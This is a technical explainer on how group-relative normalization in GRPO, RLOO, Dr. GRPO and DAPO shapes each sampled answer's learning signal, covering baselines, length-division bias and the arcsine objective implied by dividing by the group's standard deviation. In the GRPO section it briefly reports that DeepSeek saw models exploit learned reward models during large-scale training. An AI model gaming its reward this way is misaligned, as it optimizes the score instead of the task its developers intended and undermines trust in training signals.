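# How group-relative normalization makes a response's learning signal depend on the other responses in its group

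## How other samples came to set one answer's learning signal (2019 to January 2025)

Group-relative normalization turns scores into a training signal when a language model learns by reinforcement. The trainer draws several answers to one prompt, scores them, and makes each answer more or less likely according to how its score compares with the rest. The best-known method of this kind is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It spread widely in 2025 as a way to train models that reason through mathematics and code. Because the signal is relative, a correct solution that earns the same score every time may be reinforced strongly, weakly or not at all, depending on how the model's other answers scored.

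### Reward, gradient and baseline

A model that can already produce text receives a prompt x, such as a mathematics question with a known result. It writes an answer y, including its reasoning, one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Because it draws each token at random from a probability distribution, a second attempt at the same prompt usually produces a different answer. The probability that the model produces y in response to x is written π(y|x), and the reinforcement-learning literature calls π the policy. A checker compares the answer's final result with the known one and returns a reward r, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. For tasks with no known result, such as summaries or chat replies, the reward comes from a reward model, a second network trained to predict human preferences. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters to raise the average reward.

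Nobody can differentiate a checker, so the trainer differentiates the probabilities instead. The average reward on a prompt is the sum of π(y|x) r(y) over all possible answers. Its gradient is the sum of ∇π(y|x) r(y), and since ∇π = π ∇log π, that sum is again an average over sampled answers:

∇E[r] = E[r · s], where s = ∇ log π(y|x).

This is the policy gradient. The vector s is the answer's gradient, the direction in parameter space that makes y more likely. The trainer samples an answer, computes s by backpropagation, multiplies it by the reward and moves the parameters a small step in the resulting direction. Williams published the rule in 1992 as REINFORCE.

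On average, the steps point in the direction that increases expected reward, but single steps are noisy, sometimes very noisy. Suppose the checker gave a reward of 11 for a pass and 10 for a fail. The task is the same, but each update now strongly pushes up the probability of the sampled answer, even if it is wrong. The useful difference of 1 emerges only after many samples, once the pushes of size 10 have cancelled out.

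The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline b from the reward and multiply s by the difference, r − b, which is called the advantage. If b does not depend on the sampled answer, subtracting it changes the noise but not the expectation. This is because probabilities sum to one, so E[s] = Σ π ∇log π = Σ ∇π = ∇1 = 0. Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*, restate the classical result that, under suitable conditions, the least noisy choice of b is the model's average reward on that prompt. With pass/fail rewards, this average is the success rate p. A pass then has a larger advantage on prompts that the model rarely solves. Its advantage is 0.9 if the model solves the prompt one time in ten, and 0.1 if the model solves it nine times in ten.

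But p is unknown, and it changes as the model learns. For years the usual solution was to train a network to predict it. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which became the standard choice for language models. PPO uses a value model, a second network that learns to predict from the text so far how much reward will follow. A setting called λ controls how much the advantage depends on those predictions. At λ = 1, the advantage is the actual reward minus the prediction. Lower values replace more of the actual reward with further predictions.

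PPO also takes several gradient steps on each batch of samples, and it uses clipping to discourage those steps from changing the policy too much. For each token, the trainer computes the ratio of the new probability to the old one. Once that ratio has moved beyond 1 ± ε in the direction that the advantage favours (0.2 is a typical ε), moving it further no longer improves the objective. On seven simulated robotics tasks, Schulman and colleagues measured an average normalized score of 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty.

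In PPO, an answer's advantage depends on its own reward and on the value model. The other answers in the same training step affect it only through normalization over the whole batch, if it is used. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe this normalization as a common trick.

### Siblings as the baseline

Another way to estimate how well a model does on a prompt, with less computation, is to sample more answers to it. The workshop paper *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!* (Kool, van Hoof and Welling, 2019) tested this on the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. The researchers had a network process each map of 20 cities once, sampled several tours from it, and compared each tour's length with the lengths of the others. For comparison, they also trained with one tour per map,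 using as the baseline either an average over the batch or the length of the tour the network produces by always taking its top choice. Sampling several tours reached the same performance with less data. The slides for a follow-up paper, *Estimating Gradients for Discrete Distributions by Sampling Without Replacement* (Kool, van Hoof and Welling, 2020), credit the formula behind this method to a 2016 paper by Mnih and Rezende.

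Call the G answers to one prompt a group, and let rᵢ and sᵢ be the reward and the gradient of answer i. The leave-one-out baseline for answer i is the mean reward of its siblings:

bᵢ = (sum of rⱼ over all j ≠ i) / (G − 1).

This baseline changes with every draw, so the argument for a fixed b does not cover it as it stands. It needs two more facts. The model draws the answers independently of one another, and the checker computes rⱼ from answer j alone. Together these imply that bᵢ carries no information about answer i, so that the expectation of the product splits into a product of expectations:

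E[bᵢ · sᵢ] = E[bᵢ] · E[sᵢ] = E[bᵢ] · 0 = 0.

It follows that E[(rᵢ − bᵢ) · sᵢ] = E[rᵢ · sᵢ] = ∇E[r]. The other responses in the group can therefore change an individual update without changing the expected update.

That proof depends on both facts. In a second variant from Kool and colleagues, the network never draws the same tour twice, so the draws are not independent, and they had to reweight the samples to get an unbiased estimate. The requirement on the checker obviously holds for a program that compares a number with an answer key, but it fails for a reward that depends on several answers at once.

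Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, applied the leave-one-out baseline to language models that learn from human preferences, under the name REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO). They objected to PPO partly because it can require four models in memory at once: the model being trained, a frozen reference copy, the reward model and the value model. They also thought that most of its machinery addressed a problem language models do not have. PPO was developed on networks that start from random parameters, where one bad update can ruin a run, while a pretrained model already concentrates its probability on a few plausible tokens at each step. In their runs, clipping took effect less than 5% of the time on average. Because the reward arrives only at the end of the answer, they saw no reason to model each token as a separate decision and treated the whole answer as one action.

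They tested this on summaries of online posts and on helpful-and-harmless dialogue, with GPT-4 comparing each model's output to a reference text. RLOO with four answers per prompt won 77.9% of the summary comparisons, while PPO won 67.6%. On dialogue, RLOO won 43.7% and PPO won 29.2% with the Pythia model. With Llama, RLOO won 64.1% and PPO won 32.0%.

The last of these gaps is surprisingly large, and sibling answers probably don't explain all of it. In the dialogue tests, the PPO-trained models wrote 16.5 tokens on average, while the RLOO models wrote about 60, which suggests that the PPO run went wrong and wasn't a fair comparison. Ahmadian and colleagues also trained a simplified version of PPO that keeps a learned baseline but sets λ to 1 and removes the clipping. With Llama, its win rate was 52.3%, so it recovered about 20 of the 32 points without using siblings. The remaining 12 points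 combine the effects of RLOO's better baseline and the larger number of answers it draws for each prompt. The experiment does show that a trainer can remove the value model without losing performance.

### GRPO

Shao and colleagues reached nearly the same place in the same month, February 2024, from the side of mathematical reasoning. They too wanted to be rid of the value model, which is typically about as large as the model in training. It is also hard to fit, because only the last token of an answer gets a score while the value model has to be accurate at every token. They added that reward models learn from comparisons between answers to the same question, so that a signal built on such comparisons suits them. GRPO samples a group of G answers, scores them, and gives answer i the advantage

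Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ,

where r̄ is the mean of the group's rewards and σ is their standard deviation. Every token of the answer receives the same Aᵢ. The method keeps PPO's clipping. It also keeps the usual penalty for drifting away from a reference model, but moves that penalty out of the reward and into the loss, so that the advantage contains the task reward and nothing else.

In the first experiment, a learned reward model scored a large group of 64 answers for each question. Training on about 144,000 questions raised the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeekMath model from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, which contains school word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, which contains competition problems. Because these figures only compare the model before and after training, they don't show how much the group comparison contributed.

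The numerator of the GRPO advantage is RLOO in light disguise. The only difference is that r̄ includes the answer's own reward. Since the group's rewards add up to rᵢ + (G − 1)bᵢ, the mean is r̄ = (rᵢ + (G − 1)bᵢ) / G, and subtracting this from rᵢ gives

rᵢ − r̄ = ((G − 1)/G) · (rᵢ − bᵢ).

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, state this as a proposition. Strictly speaking, the group mean is a biased baseline because it includes the answer's own reward, and Gong and colleagues note that the expected gradient is (G − 1)/G of the true one. This factor is 7/8 for a group of eight and 63/64 for DeepSeekMath's groups of 64. As long as the group size G stays fixed, the factor is the same for every answer and every prompt, so a slightly larger learning rate cancels it.

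The main difference between the two methods is less settled. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists the main practical differences as the placement of the drift penalty and the use of clipping. Bay and Yearick focus on the advantage. Once the identity accounts for the mean, only the division by σ remains, and they regard it as the only step that changes what training maximizes. The DeepSeekMath description of GRPO gives reasons for the group mean but introduces the division in a single sentence, as a normalization. Most of the later argument about GRPO concerns this division.

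GRPO became famous with DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek created a model called R1-Zero by training a pretrained base model with GRPO alone, skipping the usual stage of imitating human-written solutions. Each step used 32 questions with 16 answers each. Fixed rules gave equally weighted rewards for a correct result and for the required format. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen models exploit them in large-scale training. Over the run, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

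A supplement to that work compares GRPO with PPO on MATH problems, using a smaller model. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at λ = 0.95, the default in most open-source code, but nearly caught up at λ = 1. This agrees with Ahmadian and colleagues, who saw PPO's reward fall steadily as they lowered λ from 1, and it helps explain their weak PPO results. A well-tuned value model is apparently about as good a baseline as the other responses in the group, but using the group requires no second network and no search for the right λ. The DeepSeek team also thought that value models would fare worse as answers grow longer, because the final reward is hard to predict from a partial answer when the model goes back and revises its reasoning.

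Clipping lost much of its importance during this period. DeepSeek set ε to 10 in the first reinforcement learning stage of R1, the successor to R1-Zero, compared with 0.2 in 2017. At that setting, the lower limit on the ratio never takes effect, and the upper limit does so only when a token has become eleven times as likely as before. The advantage is then the main thing that determines how hard a step pushes on each answer.

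Other developers soon adopted the method. Gong and colleagues report its use in many open-source reasoning models, along with a fast-growing number of variants, and in March 2025 Liu and colleagues wrote that practitioners preferred methods without a value model. Leading open models were now trained by comparing samples drawn for the same input, a technique that had earlier appeared in a workshop paper on delivery routes.

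### One correct answer in four groups

Replacing learned scores with pass/fail rewards makes it easy to see how an answer's learning signal depends on the other answers in its group, because the group's mean and standard deviation now depend only on how many answers pass. If k of G answers are correct, the mean is k/G and the standard deviation, with divisor G, is √(k(G − k))/G. For G = 8, the correct answer being tracked has the same text and the same reward of 1 in every row.

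| Correct answers in the group | Group mean | Standard deviation | Advantage without the division | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | 0.875 | 2.65 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | 0.125 | 0.38 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When it is the only success, GRPO pushes the answer up with a weight of 2.65. In an evenly split group the weight is 1.00, and with seven successes it is 0.38, a seventh of what the lone success received. In the last row the formula reads 0/0, which counts as zero: the model has produced a correct solution and learns nothing from it. The same happens to the wrong answers of a group in which all eight fail. (A standard deviation with divisor G − 1 would give 2.47 in the first row in place of 2.65. The pattern stays the same.)

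The advantages in a group always sum to zero, so those of wrong answers can be worked out from the table. Seven failures alongside one success get −0.38 each, while a single failure among seven successes gets −2.65.

Only some of this variation is arbitrary. A perfect value model would also give a correct answer less credit on an easy prompt than on a hard one, since its baseline would be the success rate p. The group mean estimates p from a handful of samples, so the advantage depends on both the prompt's difficulty and the luck of the sample. If p is fixed at one half, only luck changes the advantage. The leave-one-out advantage of a correct answer is then 0.5 on average, the same as a perfect value model would give. With seven other responses in the group, it typically differs from 0.5 by about 0.19. It reaches 1 when all seven fail and drops to 0 when all seven pass, each of which happens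 one time in 128. With 63 other responses, the typical deviation shrinks to about 0.06.

Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, found a form of the update that shows where the signal comes from. With the leave-one-out baseline and no division by σ, the group's update is the average over all pairs of answers of

½ (sᵢ − sⱼ)(rᵢ − rⱼ).

A pair of answers with equal rewards contributes nothing, while a mixed pair, with one correct answer and one incorrect, moves the model toward the correct one and away from the other. A group of eight answers contains 28 pairs. Of these, 7 are mixed when either one or seven answers are correct, 16 when four are, and none when all eight are.

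The smallest possible group, G = 2, shows how such uneven updates can still average out. Suppose p = ½. Half of all groups are then unanimous and produce no update. In the other half, one answer passes and one fails, and the update is on average twice the true gradient. The average over all groups therefore equals the true gradient, although any single group gives a misleading estimate of it.

Using siblings adds noise to the update, and Zhou and colleagues calculated how much. On a given prompt, the update's mean squared error equals that of an ideal update computed with the exact p, plus a remainder that shrinks with the square of the group size, G. They consider the remainder negligible at DeepSeekMath's 64 answers. Gong and colleagues refined the formula. In their version, the ratio of the remainder to the main within-prompt noise is proportional to 1/(G − 1), so it is nine times as large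 in a group of eight as in a group of 64.

Larger groups have a drawback, because a fixed number of answers then covers fewer prompts. Gong and colleagues put the best group size at 1 + √(c₃/c₁), where c₁ measures how much the true gradient differs from prompt to prompt and c₃ measures the noise that the other answers in the group add. In their experiments, the best size varied between datasets and over the course of training. In their main form, both analyses concern the update without the division by σ.

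### Mean, standard deviation and reward

A group can affect one answer's advantage through the mean or standard deviation of the group's rewards, or through the reward itself. These have different effects on training, and the unbiasedness proof covers only the mean. Subtracting the mean makes individual updates larger or smaller by chance, but it doesn't change the direction of the expected update. It only scales that update by (G − 1)/G, which is harmless.

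Dividing by the standard deviation has no such guarantee. In the table, the standard deviation is 0.331 for a group with one success and 0.5 for an even split, so the division roughly triples the advantages in the first group and doubles them in the second. Because this factor varies by group, no single learning rate can undo it. With pass/fail rewards, the division changes how much each prompt counts in the total, and therefore changes the objective that training maximizes. Liu and colleagues removed it in Dr. GRPO, their modified version of GRPO, along with a separate division by response length.

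The reward is the hardest of the three routes to notice, because it leaves the advantage formula unchanged. Suppose a trainer adds a bonus to the reward of answers that differ from the rest of their group. Answer j's reward then depends on answer i, and so does the baseline bᵢ, which is the mean of the other answers' rewards. E[bᵢ · sᵢ] may then be nonzero, so subtracting bᵢ can change the expected update.

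## Length division and longer wrong answers (March 2025 onward)

GRPO gives every token in answer i the same advantage, Aᵢ. To combine the tokens into one loss, DeepSeekMath's version averages over the Tᵢ tokens of each answer and then over the G answers in the group, so each token in answer i has the weight Aᵢ / (G · Tᵢ). In March 2025, Liu and colleagues argued that dividing by Tᵢ makes models write more than they need to, especially when they are wrong.

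In a group of eight split evenly between correct and wrong answers, each wrong answer has an advantage of −1. If one wrong answer is 100 tokens long and another is 1,000, dividing by length gives each token a weight of −0.01 in the short answer and −0.001 in the long one, leaving out the common factor 1/G. Training discourages each token of the short answer ten times as strongly, so the model gradually shifts toward longer wrong answers. Correct answers have positive advantages, so the same division favours shorter ones, with a weight of +0.01 per token for a 100-token solution and +0.001 for a 1,000-token one.

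DeepSeek's R1-Zero gave longer and longer answers throughout its training, and people commonly interpreted this as the model learning to reflect on its own work. Liu and colleagues thought length division might account for part of the growth.

### Dr. GRPO

Their remedy was Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right". It removes two terms from GRPO, the length Tᵢ and the standard deviation σ. Each token of answer i then has the weight

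(rᵢ − r̄) / (G · C),

where C is a constant such as the maximum number of tokens the model may generate. Any constant will do, since a different one only rescales the gradient. Removing Tᵢ changes how much answers of different lengths count, and removing σ changes how much prompts of different difficulty count. What remains, inside PPO's clipping, is RLOO up to a constant factor.

Liu and colleagues compared the two methods by training Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model, on MATH questions with a pass/fail reward. Answers grew longer under both methods as the reward rose, but only GRPO's kept growing once the reward began to level off. On five mathematics benchmarks, the model trained with Dr. GRPO wrote much shorter wrong answers, with no loss of accuracy. The results were similar on Llama-3.2-3B, where GRPO raised accuracy and length together. That pattern could easily be mistaken for long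 reasoning emerging after pretraining on mathematics.

Dr. GRPO removes both divisions at once, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of dividing by the standard deviation, σ. Length division is the more obvious explanation for the length curves, but σ could also have contributed. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) separates the two effects by training a one-billion-parameter model for 80 steps on GSM8K's school math problems. One variant replaces the length divisor with a constant, and another also drops σ, which gives Dr. GRPO. Only Dr. GRPO beat the standard run on both random seeds, with accuracies of 52.9% and 54.4% against 52.6%. The difference is about as large as the difference between seeds, so the accuracy benefit is unproven at this scale. Eighty steps may also be too few for a slow drift in length to matter.

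Practitioners' advice has stayed close to the original finding. The guide *What Broke & Why* (November 2026) recommends Dr. GRPO when responses keep getting longer but accuracy does not improve.

The same length bias appeared in PPO code, which does not use groups. Liu and colleagues inspected the PPO code in five popular open-source repositories, including TRL, OpenRLHF and verl, and found that all five divided the loss by response length, although PPO's published objective does not. The practice predates GRPO, and they suspect it came from pretraining, where programmers average the loss over a context of fixed length. Dividing by a fixed length is harmless, but responses in reinforcement learning vary in length, so the same division weights them unequally. Several reproductions of R1-Zero had used PPO with such code, so their growing answers were not independent evidence that length comes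 from better reasoning.

The direction of the bias depends on the task. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) describes a model that lists the objects in crowded images. A good answer may cover about 500 objects and exceed 30,000 tokens, while a poor one stops early and may be a tenth as long. Early in training, the shorter answers were more likely to have positive advantages. Length division then pushed the model toward reporting too few objects, and the developers divided by a fixed constant instead.

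### Whose length counts

Dividing by an answer's own length doesn't involve the other answers, which is why it could affect PPO as well. Another popular fix, used in *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, pools all the tokens in a group and divides by their total number, N = T₁ + … + T_G, so the divisor depends on every answer's length. *DAPO* keeps the standard-deviation division. It justifies pooling on the grounds that averaging within each answer teaches the model too little from long, high-quality reasoning and punishes too weakly the gibberish and repetition that often fill excessively long answers.

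Pooling gives every token the weight Aᵢ/N. Within a group, a longer wrong answer no longer gets a smaller penalty per token than a shorter one, but the common divisor N now depends on the length of the other answers. Suppose the two wrong answers from before belong to a group of eight with 4,000 tokens in total, and one of the other six answers then becomes 16,000 tokens longer. The table gives the weight per token of the two wrong answers, in millionths, with the advantage held at −1.

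| Divisor | 100-token answer | 1,000-token answer | Both answers, after the other one rambles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own length (GRPO) | −1,250 | −125 | −1,250 and −125 |
| All tokens in the group (DAPO) | −250 | −250 | −50 and −50 |
| Fixed constant of 20,000 (Dr. GRPO) | −6.25 | −6.25 | −6.25 and −6.25 |

Under pooling, a single long answer cuts the weight of every other token in the group to a fifth. Dividing by the fixed constant removes both effects. Pooling also slightly biases the expected update, because N includes the answer's own length. The divisor therefore depends on the answer, and the factoring step in the unbiasedness proof is no longer valid.

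In DAPO's published results for a 32-billion-parameter base model, adding pooling after three other changes raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME only from 41% to 42%. The developers valued pooling more for stability. Without it, response length and the randomness of the model's token choices both rose in a way they considered unhealthy. One of the three earlier changes was a penalty on very long answers, so training already discouraged long answers when pooling was added.

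Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, identified a further consequence of pooling. In a group with k correct answers under a pass/fail reward, the pooled objective is proportional to

(√(k(G − k)) / N) · (T̄₊ δ₊ − T̄₋ δ₋),

where T̄₊ and T̄₋ are the average lengths of the correct and wrong answers, and δ₊ and δ₋ are the average token terms on each side, with the advantage taken out. If the wrong answers are three times as long as the correct ones, the push away from mistakes has three times the weight of the push toward solutions. Averaging within each answer removes T̄₊ and T̄₋ from the expression, so the two sides balance whatever their lengths. A fixed constant does not restore this balance. It replaces N but leaves the two average lengths where they are.

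To test whether this matters, Zeng and colleagues trained two models on each of two sets of mathematics problems, changing only how they averaged. They kept GRPO's standard-deviation division in every run, which makes this a cleaner test of length weighting than the original Dr. GRPO experiment. Across six benchmarks, pooling had higher peak accuracy in three of the four settings, mostly by small margins. At the final step, averaging within each answer was ahead in three of the four, by roughly one to three percentage points. It seems that the models trained with pooling learned at least as much but lost more of it late in training.

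The paper's method, Balanced Aggregation, pools tokens separately for correct and wrong answers and weights each pool by its number of answers. It had the best final accuracy in three settings and the best peak accuracy in two. These gains are less consistent than described in the abstract, though the final-step gain was about two points in one setting. An answer's weight per token still depends on the lengths of other answers, but only those in the same pool.

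### Another reason to keep writing

Wrong answers might grow longer even without a length divisor. Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, base their argument on the special token that ends an answer. When the advantage is negative, lowering that token's probability reduces the loss, so the model becomes less likely to stop and writes more. When the advantage is positive, the update makes stopping at that point more likely. If this is the main cause, removing the length divisor, as Dr. GRPO does, doesn't fix it, because Dr. GRPO still lowers the probability of the end token for every wrong answer in a mixed group.

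They also object to the reasoning behind Dr. GRPO, arguing that looking at the divisor alone is misleading because the sum of an answer's token terms also grows with its length. This is correct about the size of the loss, since an average over 1,000 tokens need not be smaller than an average over 100. But it doesn't address the comparison with the policy gradient, which doesn't divide the sum by length. Relative to the policy gradient, GRPO gives a 1,000-token mistake a tenth of the weight it gives a 100-token one.

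The argument from the ending is also incomplete because the theorem gives the direction of change for only one token, which doesn't determine the net change in length. A negative advantage pushes down every token of the wrong answer, including the ones that led it to run long, while positive advantages push up the endings of the correct answers in the group.

As evidence, Fatemi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with PPO on four olympiad problems that it never solved. Every answer earned −0.5, and the loss fell as the answers grew longer. In their analysis, when λ is below 1, the final reward mainly affects the advantages of the last tokens, so the sum of advantages hardly depends on the length T. The loss is that sum divided by T, so for a wrong answer it shrinks as T grows. But the division by T comes from averaging over the response, which is the same division that Liu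 and colleagues found in PPO code. The experiment therefore supports Liu and colleagues' diagnosis at least as well as it supports the rival one.

Under GRPO, every response to an unsolvable problem has an advantage of zero, so the reward doesn't push answers to become longer or shorter. When Fatemi and colleagues trained on four such problems, only the penalty for drifting from the reference model still affected the updates, and answers shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. When they trained on small sets of AIME problems that the model solved between 16% and 38% of the time, accuracy rose and answers became shorter under both PPO and GRPO.

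GRPO's length division therefore does not lengthen answers in every run. The starting model probably matters a good deal. Liu and colleagues began with base models, whereas Fatemi and colleagues used models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, whose wrong answers were already very long. On MATH problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 3,518 tokens for correct answers and 11,519 for wrong ones. Some of that gap must come from hard problems, which lead to both longer answers and more failures, but wrong answers this long still leave plenty of room for shortening.

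### Can an update be neutral about length?

Liu and colleagues call Dr. GRPO unbiased because its expected update is the gradient of the success rate, apart from constant factors and the clipping. But a correct gradient isn't necessarily neutral with respect to length. Schwab (2026) notes in *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates* that Ding and colleagues have studied whether correctness and length neutrality are compatible for different classes of policies.

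An answer's gradient s is a sum with one term per token, so of the two wrong answers from the start of the section, the long one contributes 1,000 terms to the update and the short one 100. Dividing by a fixed constant keeps the gradient correct but leaves this tenfold difference in place. Dividing by length evens out the two answers, but it multiplies s by A/T instead of A, so the expected update is no longer the policy gradient in general. If neutrality means giving every answer equal weight, no choice of divisor is both neutral and correct for the gradient.

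That is a narrower problem than the one Liu and colleagues set out to fix. With a fixed constant, the weights of all the tokens in a pass/fail group add up, apart from the constant, to

Σ (rᵢ − r̄) Tᵢ = (k(G − k)/G) · (T̄₊ − T̄₋).

The total is positive when the correct answers are longer on average and negative when the wrong ones are. *Cliff* (2026) finds the same sign for GRPO's net pressure toward longer answers, and concludes that training amplifies any link between length and correctness already in the samples. On that view, a model cannot gain by padding alone. The conclusion fits a loss that weights all tokens equally. With GRPO's original averaging, Tᵢ cancels and the total is zero for every group, so it cannot be used to detect the kind of bias Liu and colleagues described. Under Dr. GRPO, length still affects the update, but through its association with reward in the group, and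 a correct gradient should reflect that association.

Schwab's analysis also explains how dividing by an answer's own length lets the other answers affect the expected update after all. The previous section relied on the fact that a baseline b drops out because E[s] = 0. With length division, the expected update on a prompt is

E[(r − b) · s / T] = ∇E[r/T] − b · ∇E[1/T],

and the last term does not vanish. Since it carries a minus sign, it pushes the average of 1/T down, which means longer answers, and it does so more strongly the higher the baseline. The term ∇E[r/T] pulls the other way, toward correct answers that are short. In GRPO, b comes from the rewards of the group. The group mean can therefore change the direction of the expected update, even though no answer's length appears in any other answer's weight.

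A biased update can still improve the model, and Schwab works out when it does not. In the main example, a model fails in 100 steps with probability 0.1, succeeds in one step with probability 0.1, and succeeds in 100 steps with probability 0.8. Length division gives the one-step success 100 times the weight of either other outcome. The update raises the score of the one-step success and lowers the scores of the other two, but it lowers the long success's score almost four times as much as the failure's, so failure becomes more likely. With these probabilities, the update makes failure more likely once the long answers are about 33 times as long as the short one.

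Such cases need fairly extreme conditions. A difference in average length between successes and failures is not enough; the lengths must also vary among the successes or among the failures. Schwab also proves that the reversal cannot happen with a natural gradient, which measures steps by how much they change the probabilities, if the model can freely adjust every outcome's probability. Neural networks don't meet that condition, because changing one answer's probability also changes others. In a simulated branching process, reward fell at first when training used length division, then recovered and overtook the reward from training without it.

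Two papers also give reasons to keep some form of length scaling. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that Dr. GRPO has less bias but noisier gradients. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) finds that safe step sizes shrink in proportion to response length. Unlike Dr. GRPO, GRPO has this scaling built in, which may be why length division stabilizes training in practice. But the result concerns the length of the model's answers to a prompt as a whole, so it does not require dividing each answer by its own length. A trainer could get much the same protection by lowering the learning rate, or raising Dr. GRPO's normally fixed constant, as answers grow longer.

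## What dividing by the standard deviation optimizes (March 2025 to July 2026)

Dr. GRPO also removes GRPO's other divisor, the standard deviation σ of the group's rewards. Liu and colleagues objected that σ is small when nearly all of a model's answers to a question pass or nearly all fail, so dividing by it gives very easy and very hard questions more weight. They called this a question-level difficulty bias. GRPO computes a separate σ for each question, whereas normalizing over a whole batch would rescale every question equally.

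The March 2025 observation about the formula left open how large the extra weight is and what this training maximizes. Later papers answered both questions exactly for pass/fail rewards. At ordinary group sizes, the answers are less worrying than the formula suggests.

The same month, Mroueh (2025) took a first step in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* by writing the advantages in terms of the success rate p. In a large group, the mean reward is close to p and the standard deviation is close to √(p(1 − p)), so a correct answer has an advantage of about √((1 − p)/p) and a wrong answer about −√(p/(1 − p)). These are 3 and −1/3 on a prompt that the model solves 10% of the time, and 1/3 and −3 on one that it solves 90% of the time. The gap between the two advantages is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 3.3 on both of these prompts and 2 on a prompt that the model solves half the time. Without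 dividing by the standard deviation, the gap is 1 on every prompt.

The gap matters when training also penalizes drift from a reference model. Mroueh considered an idealized trainer that finds the best possible policy in each round, given the success rate from the round before. After each round, the odds of success, p/(1 − p), equal the reference model's odds multiplied by

exp(1 / (β√(p(1 − p)))),

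where p is the previous success rate and β is the strength of the penalty. (A small constant, left out here, keeps the square root above zero.) Mroueh proves that, under mild assumptions, the success rate settles above the reference model's. Without the division the multiplier would be exp(1/β) for every prompt. Dividing by σ therefore has the same effect as weakening the penalty, by a factor of two on evenly split prompts and by more on lopsided ones.

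### The update from a single group

The algebra is just as short for a group of ordinary size. Bay and Yearick state the result as a theorem for any group size and any network, provided that rewards are pass/fail and the update is the first one after sampling, before clipping has any effect. The theorem does not include the division by response length.

Suppose k of the G answers are correct. Let s̄₊ be the average gradient of the correct answers and s̄₋ that of the wrong ones. Each correct answer has the advantage (G − k)/(Gσ), and each wrong answer has −k/(Gσ). Weighting the answers' gradients by these advantages and averaging over the group gives

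update = (k(G − k) / (G²σ)) · (s̄₊ − s̄₋) = σ (s̄₊ − s̄₋),

because k(G − k)/G² is σ². Without the division, the σ in the denominator is missing and the update is σ² (s̄₊ − s̄₋). For any one group, then, both methods push in the same direction, from the wrong answers toward the correct ones, and they differ only in how hard. In a group of eight the factors are as follows.

| Correct answers | Without the division (σ²) | With the division (σ) |
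|---|---|---|
| 1 or 7 | 0.109 | 0.331 |
| 2 or 6 | 0.188 | 0.433 |
| 3 or 5 | 0.234 | 0.484 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.500 |

Without the division, the factor for a group with one success is 44% of the factor for an even split. With the division, it is 66%. Dividing therefore gives hard and easy prompts more weight relative to evenly split ones, though an even split still has the largest factor. This is consistent with the large advantage of 2.65 for a lone success, because the advantage applies to that one response and the factor applies to the whole group.

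Bay and Yearick go further and call σ the length of the update. This is exactly true in their simplified model, where a prompt has a single parameter and s̄₊ − s̄₋ always equals 1. In a real network, the length of this difference varies and tends to be greater in lopsided groups, where the smaller side's average covers only one or two answers. If all the answers' gradients were equally long and at right angles to one another, GRPO's update would have the same length for every mixed group, because the squared advantages always add up to G. But much of that length is sampling noise. For a given prompt, the part that remains after averaging over the answers the model could have sampled is proportional to σ.

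### The arcsine objective

To find out what training maximizes, average over groups. For correct answers, the sum of π ∇log π is the sum of ∇π, which is ∇p, so the average gradient of a correct answer is ∇p/p. By the same reasoning, that of a wrong answer is −∇p/(1 − p). The average contrast is therefore

∇p/p + ∇p/(1 − p) = ∇p / (p(1 − p)).

In a large group σ² is close to p(1 − p). Multiplying the contrast by σ² gives ∇p, so training without the division climbs the success rate itself. Multiplying by σ gives

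∇p / √(p(1 − p)) = ∇(2 arcsin √p).

With the division, training performs gradient ascent on 2 arcsin √p. Two papers reached this result independently in October 2025: Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, and Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) later gave a proof and noted that it assumes the true mean and standard deviation, which finite groups only estimate.

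The point (√p, √(1 − p)) lies on a quarter circle, and arcsin √p is the angle that gives its position along the arc. Statisticians have long used this transformation because estimates of 2 arcsin √p are about equally noisy whatever p is. With G answers, the variance of such an estimate is roughly 1/G, whereas the variance of the plain success rate is p(1 − p)/G.

Okonkwo, Nomand and colleagues (2026), in *Prompts Live on an Arc*, show that if one measures progress as an angle, GRPO weights all prompts about equally, except those whose accuracy is near 0 or 1. If one measures progress in accuracy, the weight is greatest at these extremes. If one measures it in log-odds, whose gradient is the contrast derived above, the weight is greatest in the middle. The choice of scale explains why two papers use "difficulty bias" for opposite effects. Liu and colleagues used it for extra weight at the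 extremes, while *DisCO* (2025) uses it for a factor p(1 − p) that multiplies the contrast in a related method and shrinks toward the extremes.

### A different goal across prompts

With only one prompt, the choice of objective would matter little because, as Davis and Recht point out, maximizing any increasing function of p is then the same problem. Even with many prompts, a model that solved every prompt every time would be optimal under either objective. But prompts share parameters, so an update that helps with one can hurt another.

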